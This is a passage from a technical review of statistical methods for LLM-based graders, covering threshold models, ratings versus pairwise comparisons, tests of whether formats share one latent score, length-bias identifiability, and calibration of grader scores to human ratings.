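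Three or more anchors with continuous scores make the correlation identifiable again, even if the graders still give ratings. But the variance of the estimate is roughly ten times what it would be if all the scores were continuous. In a simulation with six graders, three anchors and 4,000 items, estimates of a true correlation of 0.3 averaged 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.13. With three simulated graders that imitated the rating habits of real people, a true correlation of zero was estimated at 0.37 on average with 431 items and 0.24 with 2,000. Sunkavalli suggests that recognizing an uncontaminated anchor takes either at least about 2,000 items or more graders. For three graders, 2,000 items seems optimistic, since the estimates were still off by 0.24 on average.

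This result concerns the difficulty of separating quality from a shared error. It doesn't rule out the easier tasks of estimating thresholds or ranking items from ordinal replies. Shared errors cause the same difficulty across formats. If a preference for long answers affects the yes/no verdict, the rating and the comparison equally, it becomes part of the latent score, and adding a fourth format affected in the same way won't expose it.

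### Ratings or comparisons

A joint fit can use any mix of ratings and comparisons, so an analyst has to decide which to collect. Licht and colleagues compared the two for measuring fear of immigration in survey answers, negativity in campaign advertisements, and grandstanding in congressional hearings. Their reference scores came from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to human comparisons. Five open models either rated each text from 1 to 9 or compared pairs of texts in both orders.

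Raw ratings did worse than comparisons because the models mostly used a few numbers. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, gave most of the advertisements a 1 or an 8. Expected scores, which average the possible ratings weighted by their token probabilities, did better than comparisons. With five worked examples in the prompt, expected scores from Qwen-2.5-72B had rank correlations of 0.87, 0.92 and 0.66 with the reference on the three tasks, compared with 0.84, 0.87 and 0.56 for its comparisons. Ratings also take less computation, since the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the number of texts.

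Comparisons recovered the spacing between texts more accurately in two of the three tasks. On grandstanding, the typical error in Qwen's scores was 0.19 for comparisons and 0.29 for expected scores, even though the expected scores ranked the texts better. The reference may favor comparisons here, because it came from the same kind of model. Expected scores also compress differences near the ends of the scale, and a threshold model could undo some of that compression without changing the order. A threshold model could do little for Llama-3.3-70B, which concentrated its probability so heavily on a few numbers that even its expected scores on the advertisements clustered around three values.

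These results favor collecting ratings with token probabilities for every item and fewer comparisons. Comparisons are most useful between items with nearly tied ratings, where they can refine the scores, and between items with clearly different ratings, where they show how sharply the grader's choices respond to the latent score.

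## Testing whether the formats share one judgment

The joint model, P(reply ≥ *k*) = Φ(*a*ₘ(θᵢ − τₘₖ)), assumes that changing the format *m* changes the discrimination *a*ₘ and the thresholds τₘₖ but not the latent score θᵢ of answer *i*. If the grader gives more weight to length in yes/no questions than in ratings, each answer needs a different score in each format, but the software will still return one compromise score per answer. The analyst therefore has to test the assumption as well as fit the model.

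### Predicting replies in a held-out format

One test is to predict replies that were not used in the estimation. In the linked example, the replies to two items implied that a third item, which the ratings place at 0.4, should get a "Yes" 34 percent of the time. Suppose the grader answers "Yes" in 70 of 100 independent calls. The standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the result is more than seven standard errors from the prediction. A "Yes" rate of 70 percent corresponds to a score of 1.3 rather than 0.4.

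The prediction is also uncertain, because it rests on the replies to the first two items. With 100 replies to each item, the predicted percentage has a standard error of about 4 points, and the difference between the prediction and the result has a standard error of about 6 points. The analyst would still reject the model if the result were 70. A result of 45 lies 2.2 standard errors from the prediction if the analyst treats the yes/no threshold as known, but only about 1.7 if the analyst allows for error in the threshold.

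With hundreds of common items, the analyst can estimate the yes/no threshold and discrimination on some of them, then use the ratings of the rest to predict their yes/no replies. Among items with a predicted rate of 34 percent, about 34 percent of replies should be "Yes". That average can be right even if half of these items get far too many "Yes" replies and the other half far too few, so the test also needs several replies per item, with fresh noise in each.

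### Item-by-format effects

A second test adds a term for each combination of item and format:

P(reply ≥ *k*) = Φ(*a*ₘ(θᵢ + δᵢₘ − τₘₖ)).

Here δᵢₘ is the amount by which format *m* raises or lowers item *i* in particular. Three constraints limit these effects to what a shared score can't explain. The effects must average zero across items, because a shift common to all items is only a change of threshold. They must average zero across formats, because a shift common to all formats belongs to the item's score. They also must not rise or fall with the score, because that pattern is a difference in discrimination.

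The larger model always fits the replies used for fitting at least as well as the shared-score model does, so the comparison should use replies that neither model was fitted to. Holding out a whole paraphrase of each prompt is best, because if the analyst holds out random calls instead, quirks of one wording will look like effects of the format.

The size of the format effects matters more than whether they are exactly zero. If the shared scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the independent format effects have a standard deviation of 0.1, an item's scores in two formats correlate at 0.99. If the effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation is 0.80. The analyst can also check whether the effects are related to length, topic or style. But with only two formats, the analyst can't tell from the data which one departs from the shared score.

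### When a threshold can reverse an order

Suppose item *x* has a higher latent score than item *y* (θₓ > θᵧ), and the noise has the same spread σ for both. Then (θₓ − τ)/σ is larger than (θᵧ − τ)/σ for any threshold τ. Since Φ is increasing, *x* is more likely than *y* to exceed the threshold. This holds at every τ, so moving the threshold changes both percentages but not their order.

The argument holds for any noise distribution, as long as it is the same for both items, and σ may differ between formats. It also covers average ratings, because the expected rating on a 1–5 scale is 1 plus the probabilities of reaching 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each of these probabilities is higher for *x*. So if one format clearly favors *x* and another clearly favors *y*, the two formats can't share a score with noise that is equal for both items.

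The proof fails when the noise differs between items. Suppose *A* has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and *B* has a mean of 0.2 and a spread of 2. At a threshold of −1, the grader accepts *A* 84 percent of the time and *B* 73 percent. At a threshold of 1, it accepts *A* 16 percent of the time and *B* 34 percent. The grader therefore accepts *A* more often in a lenient format and *B* more often in a strict one, even though neither item's distribution has changed.

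This exception has a limited form, which an analyst can check. The two acceptance curves cross once, at

τ = (*m*₂*s*₁ − *m*₁*s*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂),

where *m* and *s* are the means and spreads. For *A* and *B* the crossing is at −0.2, where the grader accepts each of them 58 percent of the time. Below that point the steadier item does better, and above it the noisier one does. If the noisier item instead loses ground as the format becomes stricter, unequal normal noise can't be the reason. Repeated ratings help here, because their distribution over several thresholds gives an estimate of each item's own spread.

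### Cycles

Comparisons can test for a single set of scores within one format. Under a Thurstonian model, the item with the higher mean wins more than half of its comparisons, even if the items have different spreads, so the majority verdicts must follow the order of the means. If *x* usually beats *y*, *y* usually beats *z* and *z* usually beats *x*, no set of scores can fit the results. A stable cycle is therefore harder to reconcile with a single set of scores than a reversal between formats is, provided that the analyst has balanced the order of presentation.

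Cycles in single verdicts are much weaker evidence. If a grader picks winners at random among equally good answers, about a quarter of triples will be cycles, or about 30 of the 120 triples that ten answers form. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) traces the standard test to Kendall and Smith, who counted the circular triads in a set of comparisons. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) uses a related measure, the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent order, with ties allowed.

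Both measures give a cycle among answers of nearly equal quality the same weight as one among answers of very different quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that dominate measures of inconsistency often matter least for recovering a ranking. A threshold model implies the same, since pairs close in quality produce the least stable verdicts and their order matters least. The analyst should repeat the comparisons and count only cycles in which each majority is too large to attribute to chance.

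### A test with dollar values

The closest thing to a full test of a shared score concerns prices, not the quality of answers. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six language models a short description of a person's priorities, such as keeping the fare low. They then asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In an item question, the model estimates the most the person would pay for one item. In a pair question, the model sees two items with listed prices and estimates how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

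Both replies are in dollars, so replies in one format should predict replies in the other. Suppose a model estimates that a person would pay $260 for one room and $390 for another, and the listed prices are $200 and $300. The first room is worth $60 more than it costs and the second $90 more, so the answer to the pair question should be the difference, $30.

The study used three descriptions in each of three domains, which gives nine groups of questions per model. Each model answered all 300 questions 15 times. For every group, Ford and colleagues gave each item the dollar value that best fit the average replies to both kinds of question. They made no assumption about how value depends on travel time, floor space or star rating, so the remaining error is the smallest possible for any single set of values. To see how much error chance alone would produce, they simulated replies that varied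 as much as the real ones around exactly consistent values, and refitted the values 2,000 times.

After correcting for nine tests, the study rejected a shared set of values in all nine groups for five of the six models, and in four groups for Qwen 3.6. The table shows the typical remaining error in each domain, in dollars and as a share of the average listed price. Its last two columns cover 48 pairs of offers for which the study compared the pair answer directly with the difference between the two item answers.

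| Model | Flights | Apartments (monthly rent) | Hotels | Answers differ beyond chance | Answers favor opposite offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 (4.6%) | $38 (1.6%) | $109 (19.9%) | 41 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 (2.1%) | $48 (2.0%) | $104 (18.9%) | 37 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 (4.0%) | $52 (2.2%) | $106 (19.2%) | 40 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 (3.0%) | $74 (3.2%) | $128 (23.2%) | 31 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
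| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 (4.9%) | $142 (6.1%) | $198 (36.0%) | 42 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 (5.0%) | $65 (2.8%) | $247 (44.9%) | 20 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

Qwen's errors were the largest of the six models for flights and hotels and the third largest for apartments, so its replies must vary more from call to call. This variation makes any inconsistency harder to establish, so Qwen's having fewer rejections does not show that it is the most consistent model.

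The errors for flights and apartments are small enough for many applications. The hotel errors are at least four times as large relative to price, partly because of the design. The flight questions had 19 free values to fit 38 averages, while the hotel questions had 3 to fit 23, so the flight values could absorb more of the inconsistency. That alone would make the hotel errors only about a third larger. The hotel offers were also extreme. One was a half-star room at $1,000 a night, and it is hard to say what a sensible answer to that would be.

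The study also tested whether answers to pair questions were consistent with each other. If a model's answers put offer *b* at $20 more than offer *a*, and offer *c* at $30 more than *b*, its direct comparison of *a* and *c* should give $50. The direct answer differed from the sum of the steps beyond chance in 6 to 69 percent of 96 comparisons, depending on the model, and the two implied opposite preferences in at most four. In a small additional test on four pairs of offers, every model's error was larger with 8 or 16 small steps than with two.

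Ford and colleagues did not test ratings of answers, and their result does not carry over directly, because their hypothesis allows no free thresholds or discrimination and is therefore stricter than a threshold model. If a model's pair answers were always half of what its item answers implied, their test would reject a shared value, but a threshold model would fit perfectly with a lower discrimination for the pair questions.

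This could even produce opposite choices. Suppose the item answers for the two rooms are 30 percent too low, at $182 and $273. These are $18 and $27 below the listed prices, so the first room now looks like the better offer. The model's value for the second room is still higher, and only the unit has changed.

The result counts against assuming that two formats share a unit because their replies look alike. Both kinds of question asked for dollar amounts, but the amounts differed. The study used only one wording for each kind of question, so some of the mismatch may come from the wording. Katoch and colleagues' joint model of ratings and comparisons makes a similar assumption with less justification, because ratings and comparisons have no unit in common.

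### Levels that shift while the order holds

When only the rating scale changes, the items often stay in nearly the same order. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) tested three models that return a choice or a score directly, without writing text. The models rated 1,500 texts each for humor, helpfulness and relevance, first on scales with four or five levels and then on scales with three and seven. With seven levels, the humor ratings of one model, Jev, fell by 7.6 percent of the scale's range, and with three levels its relevance ratings rose by 5.9 percent. Jev's rank correlations with its original ratings still ranged from 0.963 to 0.996. Another model, Clef Flash, had lower correlations for relevance, between 0.903 and 0.938.

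Thresholds can account for most of this, because the level descriptions changed along with their number. But noise around a shared score can't explain another result in the same study. When Agrawal and Mamidi asked which of two answers was less helpful, instead of which was more helpful, Clef chose the same answer both times in 67.7 percent of pairs. If both choices came from a shared score, a grader that picks an answer as the better one with probability *p* should pick it as the worse one with probability 1 − *p*. The two choices would then match with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half.

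The most likely explanation is that Clef often answered as if the word "less" were missing. Its agreement with human preferences fell from 62 to 46 percent under the new question, and a model that always answered as if the question had not changed would have scored 38. Clef may have kept the same judgment and misread the question. For someone who uses the replies, this is as bad as a changed judgment, and adjusting the thresholds does not fix it. The third model, Perplexity Decider, showed no clear loss of agreement.

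Thresholds mattered a great deal in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026), in which GPT-4o-mini judged 232 conference submissions from their abstracts. The model rated each paper from 1 to 10 and also compared papers in pairs, which were converted into scores with the Elo formula used to rank chess players. The two methods ordered the papers about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.42 and 0.41 with the human reviewers' scores. But almost all the direct ratings were 6 or higher. With a cutoff of 6, only 4 percent of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6 were rejected using the direct ratings, compared with 66 percent using the Elo scores.

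In a larger run on all 11,513 scored submissions, Huang and Zhou gave each method its own cutoff, chosen so that it rejected the same share of papers as the reviewers' scores did. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, rose from 0.004 to 0.112 for the ratings, compared with 0.079 for the Elo scores. Most of the apparent advantage of comparisons had come from where the scores fell relative to the cutoff.

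Similar accuracy does not show that the two formats share one judgment. Two sets of scores that each correlate at about 0.4 with a third can correlate with each other anywhere from about −0.65 to 1. Huang and Zhou report that the two methods make partly independent errors. Testing for a shared score requires comparing the formats item by item.

### Whether formats construct preferences

Some psychologists think people construct a preference while they answer a question, rather than reveal a stored one, and that the form of the question affects what they construct. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two road-safety programs. One would hold annual deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the other to 570 for $12 million. When people chose between the programs, about two thirds took the one that saved more lives. Other people saw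 the programs with one cost missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally attractive. Only a few percent of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives.

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic concluded that the most important attribute gets more weight in a choice than in a matching task. If the same is true of grading, accuracy might have a weight of 0.6 in comparisons and 0.4 in ratings, with style getting the rest. An accurate but dull answer would then beat a stylish but inaccurate one in comparisons but get a lower rating. Moving a threshold can't undo this reversal. A model with separate latent scores for accuracy and style could fit both formats, but it would have no single score to report.

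Hsee (1996) found that people's preferences can reverse when they judge things side by side instead of alone. People who saw only one of two second-hand music dictionaries offered more for the one with 10,000 entries and a perfect cover than for the one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one. Hsee argues that this happens because the number of entries is hard to judge without something to compare it with, whereas a torn cover is obviously a defect. An AI grader that rates one answer at a time could have the same difficulty with an attribute such as thoroughness.

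Language models respond differently to joint and separate presentation. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose sums from £0.20 to £12. For two of the models, the fitted curves imply that winning £12 would feel about twice as good as winning £0.20 when each prompt contained one outcome, and more than 50 times as good when one prompt contained them all. The spacing changed greatly, but the larger win was still rated better. This result contradicts the strongest kind of format invariance, in which only the origin and unit may differ, but is compatible with the weaker kinds.

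Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, looked for the same kind of effect in grading. Four open models from the Llama and Qwen families rated answers from 1 to 7 and also compared them in both orders. In one experiment, the researchers rewrote the grader's lower-ranked answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its content. The grader then switched to the rewritten answer in about 35 percent of cases when it compared the answers directly, but in only 9 percent when its preference was inferred from ratings.

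In another experiment, the graders judged pairs of answers only on whether they followed the formatting instructions. Both answers followed all of them, but one had a more appealing style. The ratings tied in 85 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the grader, while the comparisons tied in only 2 to 7 percent, although the prompt allowed ties.

A shared score could produce much of this pattern. If assertive wording adds a little to an answer's latent score, two answers that both deserve a 7 will still get a 7, but a comparison with little noise will favor the assertive one nearly every time. The ratings would then be robust only because they are coarse. Tripathi and colleagues averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities. Two different texts would rarely get exactly the same average, so the researchers presumably rounded the averages before counting ties.

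Their third experiment is harder to reconcile with a shared score. Here the assertive answer broke one, two or all three of the formatting instructions, and the other answer followed them all. The compliant answer still got the higher rating about as often as before, but the comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the assertive answer broke only one or two instructions. So in at least some pairs, a grader rated the compliant answer higher but preferred the other one in a comparison, which could not happen if both formats relied on the same score with equal noise.

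A grader's preference between two answers may also depend on which other answers it sees. When Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama models rank three answers and then replaced one of the three, the order of the remaining two reversed in 7 to 17 percent of cases. They don't say how often the order reversed when the models ranked the same three answers again, so an unknown part of these reversals is noise.

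Comparisons can also reveal real differences that ratings miss. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on a 0–100 scale and gave two answers to the same prompt identical scores 67 percent of the time. Asking the model to compare the answers directly substantially improved its choices on 7,000 matched pairs. Whether a comparison informs or distracts the model seems to depend on how the answers differ. This favors estimating item-by-format effects over treating one format as the true one.

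### Forced choices that hide indifference

A grader that must name a winner will name one even if it has no preference. Its choice may then depend on presentation order or some trivial feature, and if that dependence is consistent, it can look like a strong preference. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 language models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, mattered more. When the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", they gave a neutral reply 48 to 100 percent of the time.

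Mahajan and colleagues then compared each model's ranking of the values with a ranking derived from its choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2 when both formats forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when only the abstract questions allowed neutral replies, apparently because the remaining choices reflected firmer preferences. When both formats allowed neutral replies, the correlation dropped to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive choices remained to build a ranking.

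The number of neutral replies doesn't directly measure indifference either. Agrawal and Mamidi added a "no preference" option to their comparisons. On 187 pairs of jokes where most people had said neither was funnier, Perplexity Decider chose it 88 times, Jev 43 times and Clef 19 times. On 53 pairs of answers that people had judged equally helpful overall, the three graders never chose it.

A threshold model with a band for ties predicts that neutral replies will occur mostly for pairs with close scores. If "Depends" is just as common for pairs whose scores are far apart, it means something other than a small difference, and the analyst should not code it as a tie.

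### Bond and Lang's objection

Even if a grader passes all of these tests, a further objection comes from research on happiness, where survey respondents call themselves "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that such replies almost never show which of two groups is happier on average, because they fix the latent scale only up to an increasing transformation. If one stretches the scale at the top or the bottom and moves the thresholds with it, every reply keeps the same probability.

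As the earlier example with square roots showed, such a change of scale can reverse the order of two averages. With normally distributed scores, this can happen whenever the spreads differ. For example, one model's answers might have latent scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and another's a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 2, so the second model is better on average. Replacing each score *X* with −exp(−*X*) keeps all the answers in the same order but spreads out the worst ones. The means become −1.6 and −6.0, so the first model is now better on average, because the second model's worst answers pull its mean down.

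Bond and Lang prove that whenever two groups have normally distributed scores with different spreads, some order-preserving transformation of the scores reverses the ranking of their means. The ranking holds on every scale only if the spreads are exactly equal, which almost never happens in a large sample. They reversed standard findings in nine areas of happiness research using transformations they consider plausible.

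For AI graders, the objection means that agreement between formats can't show which scale is right, because two formats that share a score on one scale also share its transformed version. Assuming equal noise for all items does single out one scale, apart from its origin and unit, but a stretched scale with unequal noise would fit the replies just as well.

One reply is to compare medians. Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2019), in *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?*, point out that an increasing transformation never changes which of two medians is higher. In a normal distribution the median equals the mean, so many earlier findings still hold for medians. In the example, the second model's median answer is better on every scale. This shows which model's typical answer is better, but someone who cares about rare, very bad answers still needs averages.

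*How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020) shows that relabeling the categories can reverse an effect only if the effect changes direction along the scale. An analyst can check this for two models rated from 1 to 5. If one model has the larger share of ratings at or above every level from 2 to 5, no renumbering that keeps the categories in order can put the other ahead on average. If one model has both more 1s and more 5s, which model comes out ahead depends on the spacing between the numbers. The check does not cover differences among answers within one category. Bond and Lang's method relies on such differences, but Kaiser and Vendrik consider them too speculative to overturn a finding.

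The newest reply, *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025), measures how much a rating scale would have to be distorted to reverse a result. Kaiser and Lepinteur found in experiments that people use rating scales almost linearly. They then reanalyzed 73 economics papers on wellbeing. About 60 percent of the results could change sign if any increasing transformation of the scale were allowed, but only about 25 percent could under transformations as mild as those seen in the experiments. Ratios of effects, such as the harm of unemployment relative to the benefit of income, were much less stable than signs.

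That defense is based on how people use scales, and AI graders may use them differently. The models in Marks and Vollberg's experiment gave strongly curved ratings to outcomes presented one at a time, and most graders also rate answers one at a time. Until someone measures the curvature for a particular grader, the order of its latent scores is more trustworthy than the ratios of the gaps between them.

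## Linking the latent score to human judgment

A grader can pass every test of a shared score and still be wrong, because a bias that is the same in all formats causes no disagreement between them. Suppose a grader likes long answers. Let *q*ᵢ be the quality of answer *i*, *x*ᵢ its length in standard deviations from the average, and *c* the strength of the grader's taste for length. In every format *m*,

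P(reply ≥ *k*) = Φ(*a*ₘ(*q*ᵢ + *cx*ᵢ − τₘₖ)).

A threshold is the same for every answer, so it can't absorb a term that changes with the answer's length. The joint model therefore includes that term in its estimated latent score, θᵢ = *q*ᵢ + *cx*ᵢ, which fits every format.

For example, if *c* is 0.5, a short answer with a quality of 1.0 and a length of −1 has a latent score of 0.5, and a long answer with a quality of 0.4 and a length of 1 has a latent score of 0.9. With a discrimination of 1 and a yes/no threshold of 0.8, the grader accepts the long answer 54 percent of the time and the short one 38 percent. It also gives the long answer higher ratings on average and prefers it in 61 percent of comparisons, so all three formats favor the worse answer.

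If a grader's preference for length differs between formats, the item-by-format effects identify only the difference. Preferences of 0.5 for yes/no verdicts and 0.1 for ratings produce the same disagreement between formats as preferences of 0.2 and −0.2.

### Why more replies do not help

An obvious remedy is to add length to the model, estimate *c* and subtract its effect. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons alone can't supply the estimate. If we add any number *d* to *c* and subtract *dx*ᵢ from each quality, the latent score stays the same:

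(*q*ᵢ − *dx*ᵢ) + (*c* + *d*)*x*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ + *cx*ᵢ.

In the example, a taste for length of 0.5 with qualities of 1.0 and 0.4 fits exactly as well as no taste for length with qualities of 0.5 and 0.9. The proof concerns comparisons, but the same substitution also leaves ratings and yes/no verdicts unchanged. Adding formats therefore doesn't help separate quality from taste for length, because each answer has its own free quality and only one length. Position bias is easier to estimate because the same pair can appear in both orders. Katoch and colleagues could estimate a length effect on MT-Bench because they gave each model one score, while its answers varied in length.

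Xu and colleagues checked the result on 48 sets of real verdicts from four open models. They moved *c* by up to one unit in either direction, re-estimated the qualities each time, and found that the log-likelihood stayed the same to four decimal places. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

Software will still report a value for *c* if the model includes priors that pull the qualities and *c* toward zero. The estimate is then

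*c* = Cov(θ, *x*) / (Var(*x*) + *s*),

where θ is the latent score and *s* is a small term that depends on the priors. The model attributes to bias whatever part of the latent score rises with length, which amounts to assuming that quality and length are unrelated. Applied to just the two answers in the example, with *s* ignored, the formula gives a *c* of 0.2 and a corrected score of 0.7 for both. It misses the true values because the shorter answer really was better.

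The correction works when the assumption is true. Xu and colleagues built short texts about the Moon from true and false statements, and padded half of them with authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content. Fifteen graders compared the texts to find the best five of 30. For five of the cheaper graders, the correction raised the share of the best five they found by 20 to 32 percentage points, with Llama-3.1-8B going from 50 to 82 percent. Most of the stronger graders found all five without the correction. Regressing the padding out of the scores did equally well, as we would expect if the assumption explains the gains.

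On a benchmark of summaries where people gave longer summaries higher scores, the same correction lowered the share of top summaries found from 52 to 43 percent. In simulations, its benefit shrank as the correlation between quality and length grew, and it started to do harm once that correlation reached a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the settings. An analyst can't estimate the correlation without trusted measurements of quality.

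### Paired versions and trusted labels

One way to measure *c* is to write a short and a long version of the same answer and give both the same quality in the model. If their lengths are −1 and 1 and *c* is 0.5, their latent scores differ by 1.0, so the long version should win 76 percent of comparisons. The analyst can then estimate *c* from the observed percentage. When Xu and colleagues analyzed paired texts this way, the likelihood had a clear peak, which became sharper as they added pairs.

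This design works only if the edit leaves quality unchanged. If the longer version explains a difficult step, a preference for it may be justified. The kind of edit also matters. GPT-4o-mini always preferred the elaborated version of equally accurate text in a separate test by Xu and colleagues, but graders penalized obvious filler. An estimate from one kind of padding therefore may not apply to natural differences in length between answers.

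Trusted labels can also help decide whether a correction is justified. Xu and colleagues propose applying it only if the corrected scores agree with a small set of trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With 40 comparisons, this rule applied the correction in 59 percent of the cases where padding was unrelated to quality. It never applied it where length was a sign of quality, although with only 60 independent sets of texts, the true error rate could be as high as 6 percent. With five comparisons, the rule applied only 22 percent of the useful corrections.

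### From the grader's score to a human rating

Bridge, the method of Maia Polo and colleagues, uses human labels to estimate the correction itself. It has four steps:

1. Estimate the grader's latent score *Z*ᴸ for each answer from the probabilities it gives to the ratings, as described earlier.
2. Assume that this score is a rescaled human score plus the effects of measured features such as length: *Z*ᴸ = β*Z*ᴴ + γ*x*.
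3. Rearrange the equation to get the human score, *Z*ᴴ = (*Z*ᴸ − γ*x*) / β, and fit β, γ and a separate set of human thresholds to the human ratings by ordered logistic regression.
4. For a new answer, use the fitted values to predict the probability of each human rating.

In the example, a β of 1 and a γ of 0.5 convert the grader's scores of 0.5 and 0.9 back into 1.0 and 0.4. The method can handle comparisons the same way, with each feature measured as the difference between the two answers.

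Human labels make it possible to estimate γ, which measures the grader's taste for length relative to people's. If people also like length, with a strength of *c*ᴴ, their score is *q* + *c*ᴴ*x*. When β is 1, γ equals *c* − *c*ᴴ, so the corrected score keeps any taste for length that people share with the grader. People in effect act as one more format, and comparing the grader with them can expose only the biases they don't share. Maia Polo and colleagues accept this because they want the corrected score to agree with people, and removing a feature that both people and graders value would reduce that agreement.

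Bridge was tested with six graders on about 2,800 answers from BiGGen Bench, which cover many kinds of task and are rated from 1 to 5, and on 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers. With 20 to 320 human labels, Bridge predicted human judgments with better accuracy, calibration and log loss than the graders' raw probabilities did. Most of the gain came from rescaling the latent score and fitting human thresholds, without any features. Neither change alters the order of the latent scores as long as β is positive.

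When Maia Polo and colleagues added features, they found that all six graders gave brevity more credit than people did. On Chatbot Arena, the graders also gave less credit than people for creativity and more for bold text. This is consistent with GPT-4o-mini's preference for elaborated text about the Moon, since a grader can reward elaboration but do so less than people do.

The brevity result may still be partly an artifact, because Bridge assumes that the grader's score contains no errors beyond the effects of the listed features. Suppose human scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with length, and the grader's scores equal the human ones plus random errors with a standard deviation of 0.87. Because of these errors, length helps to predict the human rating even when the grader's score is known, so the regression gives length a positive weight. Step 3 converts that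 weight to a γ of about −0.5, which makes the grader appear to favor brevity even though its errors are unrelated to length.

The size of the estimates is consistent with this explanation. The length coefficients for GPT-4.1-nano, a small model that probably makes more errors, were −0.83 on BiGGen Bench and −2.05 on Chatbot Arena, compared with −0.39 and −0.54 for GPT-4.1. Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge when the features affect the grader's score nonlinearly, but their simulation had no random errors in the grader's score and no correlation between the features and human preference. This problem affects the interpretation of γ more than the predictions, which can improve if length carries real information.

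Human raters also don't share a single standard. In *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025), 24 trained annotators rated conversations from 1 to 4, and the distribution of ratings differed greatly between annotators. *LLM-RUBRIC* therefore trained a small network with separate parameters for each annotator. A single set of human thresholds fitted to pooled ratings describes an average rater who may not resemble any actual rater.

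### Placing graders on a human scale

Bridge starts with the grader's scale and converts it. Sachdeva and Boudol started with a hate-speech scale calibrated on ratings from more than 11,000 people. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values from those ratings, and estimated only each grader's thresholds and severity, meaning its reluctance to choose answers that rate a comment as more hateful.

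All nine graders were less severe than the median person, so they labeled comments hateful more readily. But a single severity value per grader did not describe them well, as 30 of the 90 combinations of grader and question departed significantly from the prediction. The graders applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their general severity implied, but were mostly more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. Severity also varied with the group a comment targeted, and all nine graders rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than expected. Subtracting one severity value per grader would leave these differences in the scores.

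Sachdeva and Boudol also built a scale from the graders' ratings alone. It ranked the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale (rank correlation 0.916), but placed questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide much farther apart. Either scale would work for ranking comments, but the sizes of the gaps between comments could differ.

### Calibrating from a few labels

An analyst who only wants to predict human ratings can map the grader's replies directly to them. *CORDIAL* (Wang, Wang and Halgamuge, 2026) does this with five parameters. A temperature softens overconfident probabilities, an offset shifts the ratings up or down, and a gain stretches or compresses them. A concentration sets how widely the corrected probability spreads around the shifted rating, and a strength sets how much weight the grader gets relative to the overall distribution of human ratings. If a grader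 puts all its probability on 4 stars and the offset is 0.5, the corrected prediction is centered at 4.5 and gives 4 and 5 stars equal probability, before any weight goes to the overall distribution.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the grader gives one text at least as high a probability as another of reaching each level of the scale, the corrected probabilities preserve that order. This holds because raising the center of the bell-shaped curve always moves probability toward higher ratings. More flexible methods can lose this property when labels are scarce. With 20 labels, two of them noticeably reversed some adjacent ratings in 45 to 80 percent of fits. The full CORDIAL system can also reverse ratings, because it averages in simpler calibrators that the proof does not cover, but it did so noticeably in at most 10 percent of fits.

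In tests on product reviews and on transcripts rated for sentiment, CORDIAL had the lowest log loss of nine methods in 76 of 80 settings with 5 to 100 labels. More flexible methods overtook it once they had enough data. Wang and colleagues estimate the crossover as

*n* = (difference in number of parameters) / (2 × gap in log loss with unlimited data).

On a five-point scale, the strongest flexible method has 30 parameters. For music reviews, its eventual advantage was 0.018, so the formula gives 25/0.036, or about 700 labels. It first had a clear lead at 1,000 labels.

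Quantile matching is simpler still. It replaces each grader rating *j* with the human rating at the same percentile:

*g*(*j*) = *F*ᴴ⁻¹(*F*ᴳ(*j*)),

where *F*ᴳ and *F*ᴴ are the cumulative distributions of the grader's and the human ratings. If the grader gives 60 percent of answers a 4 or lower and people give 60 percent a 3 or lower, a 4 becomes a 3. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared 17 calibration methods on five datasets and ranked quantile matching first overall. It reduced the typical error from about 0.77 points to 0.53 on a five-point scale.

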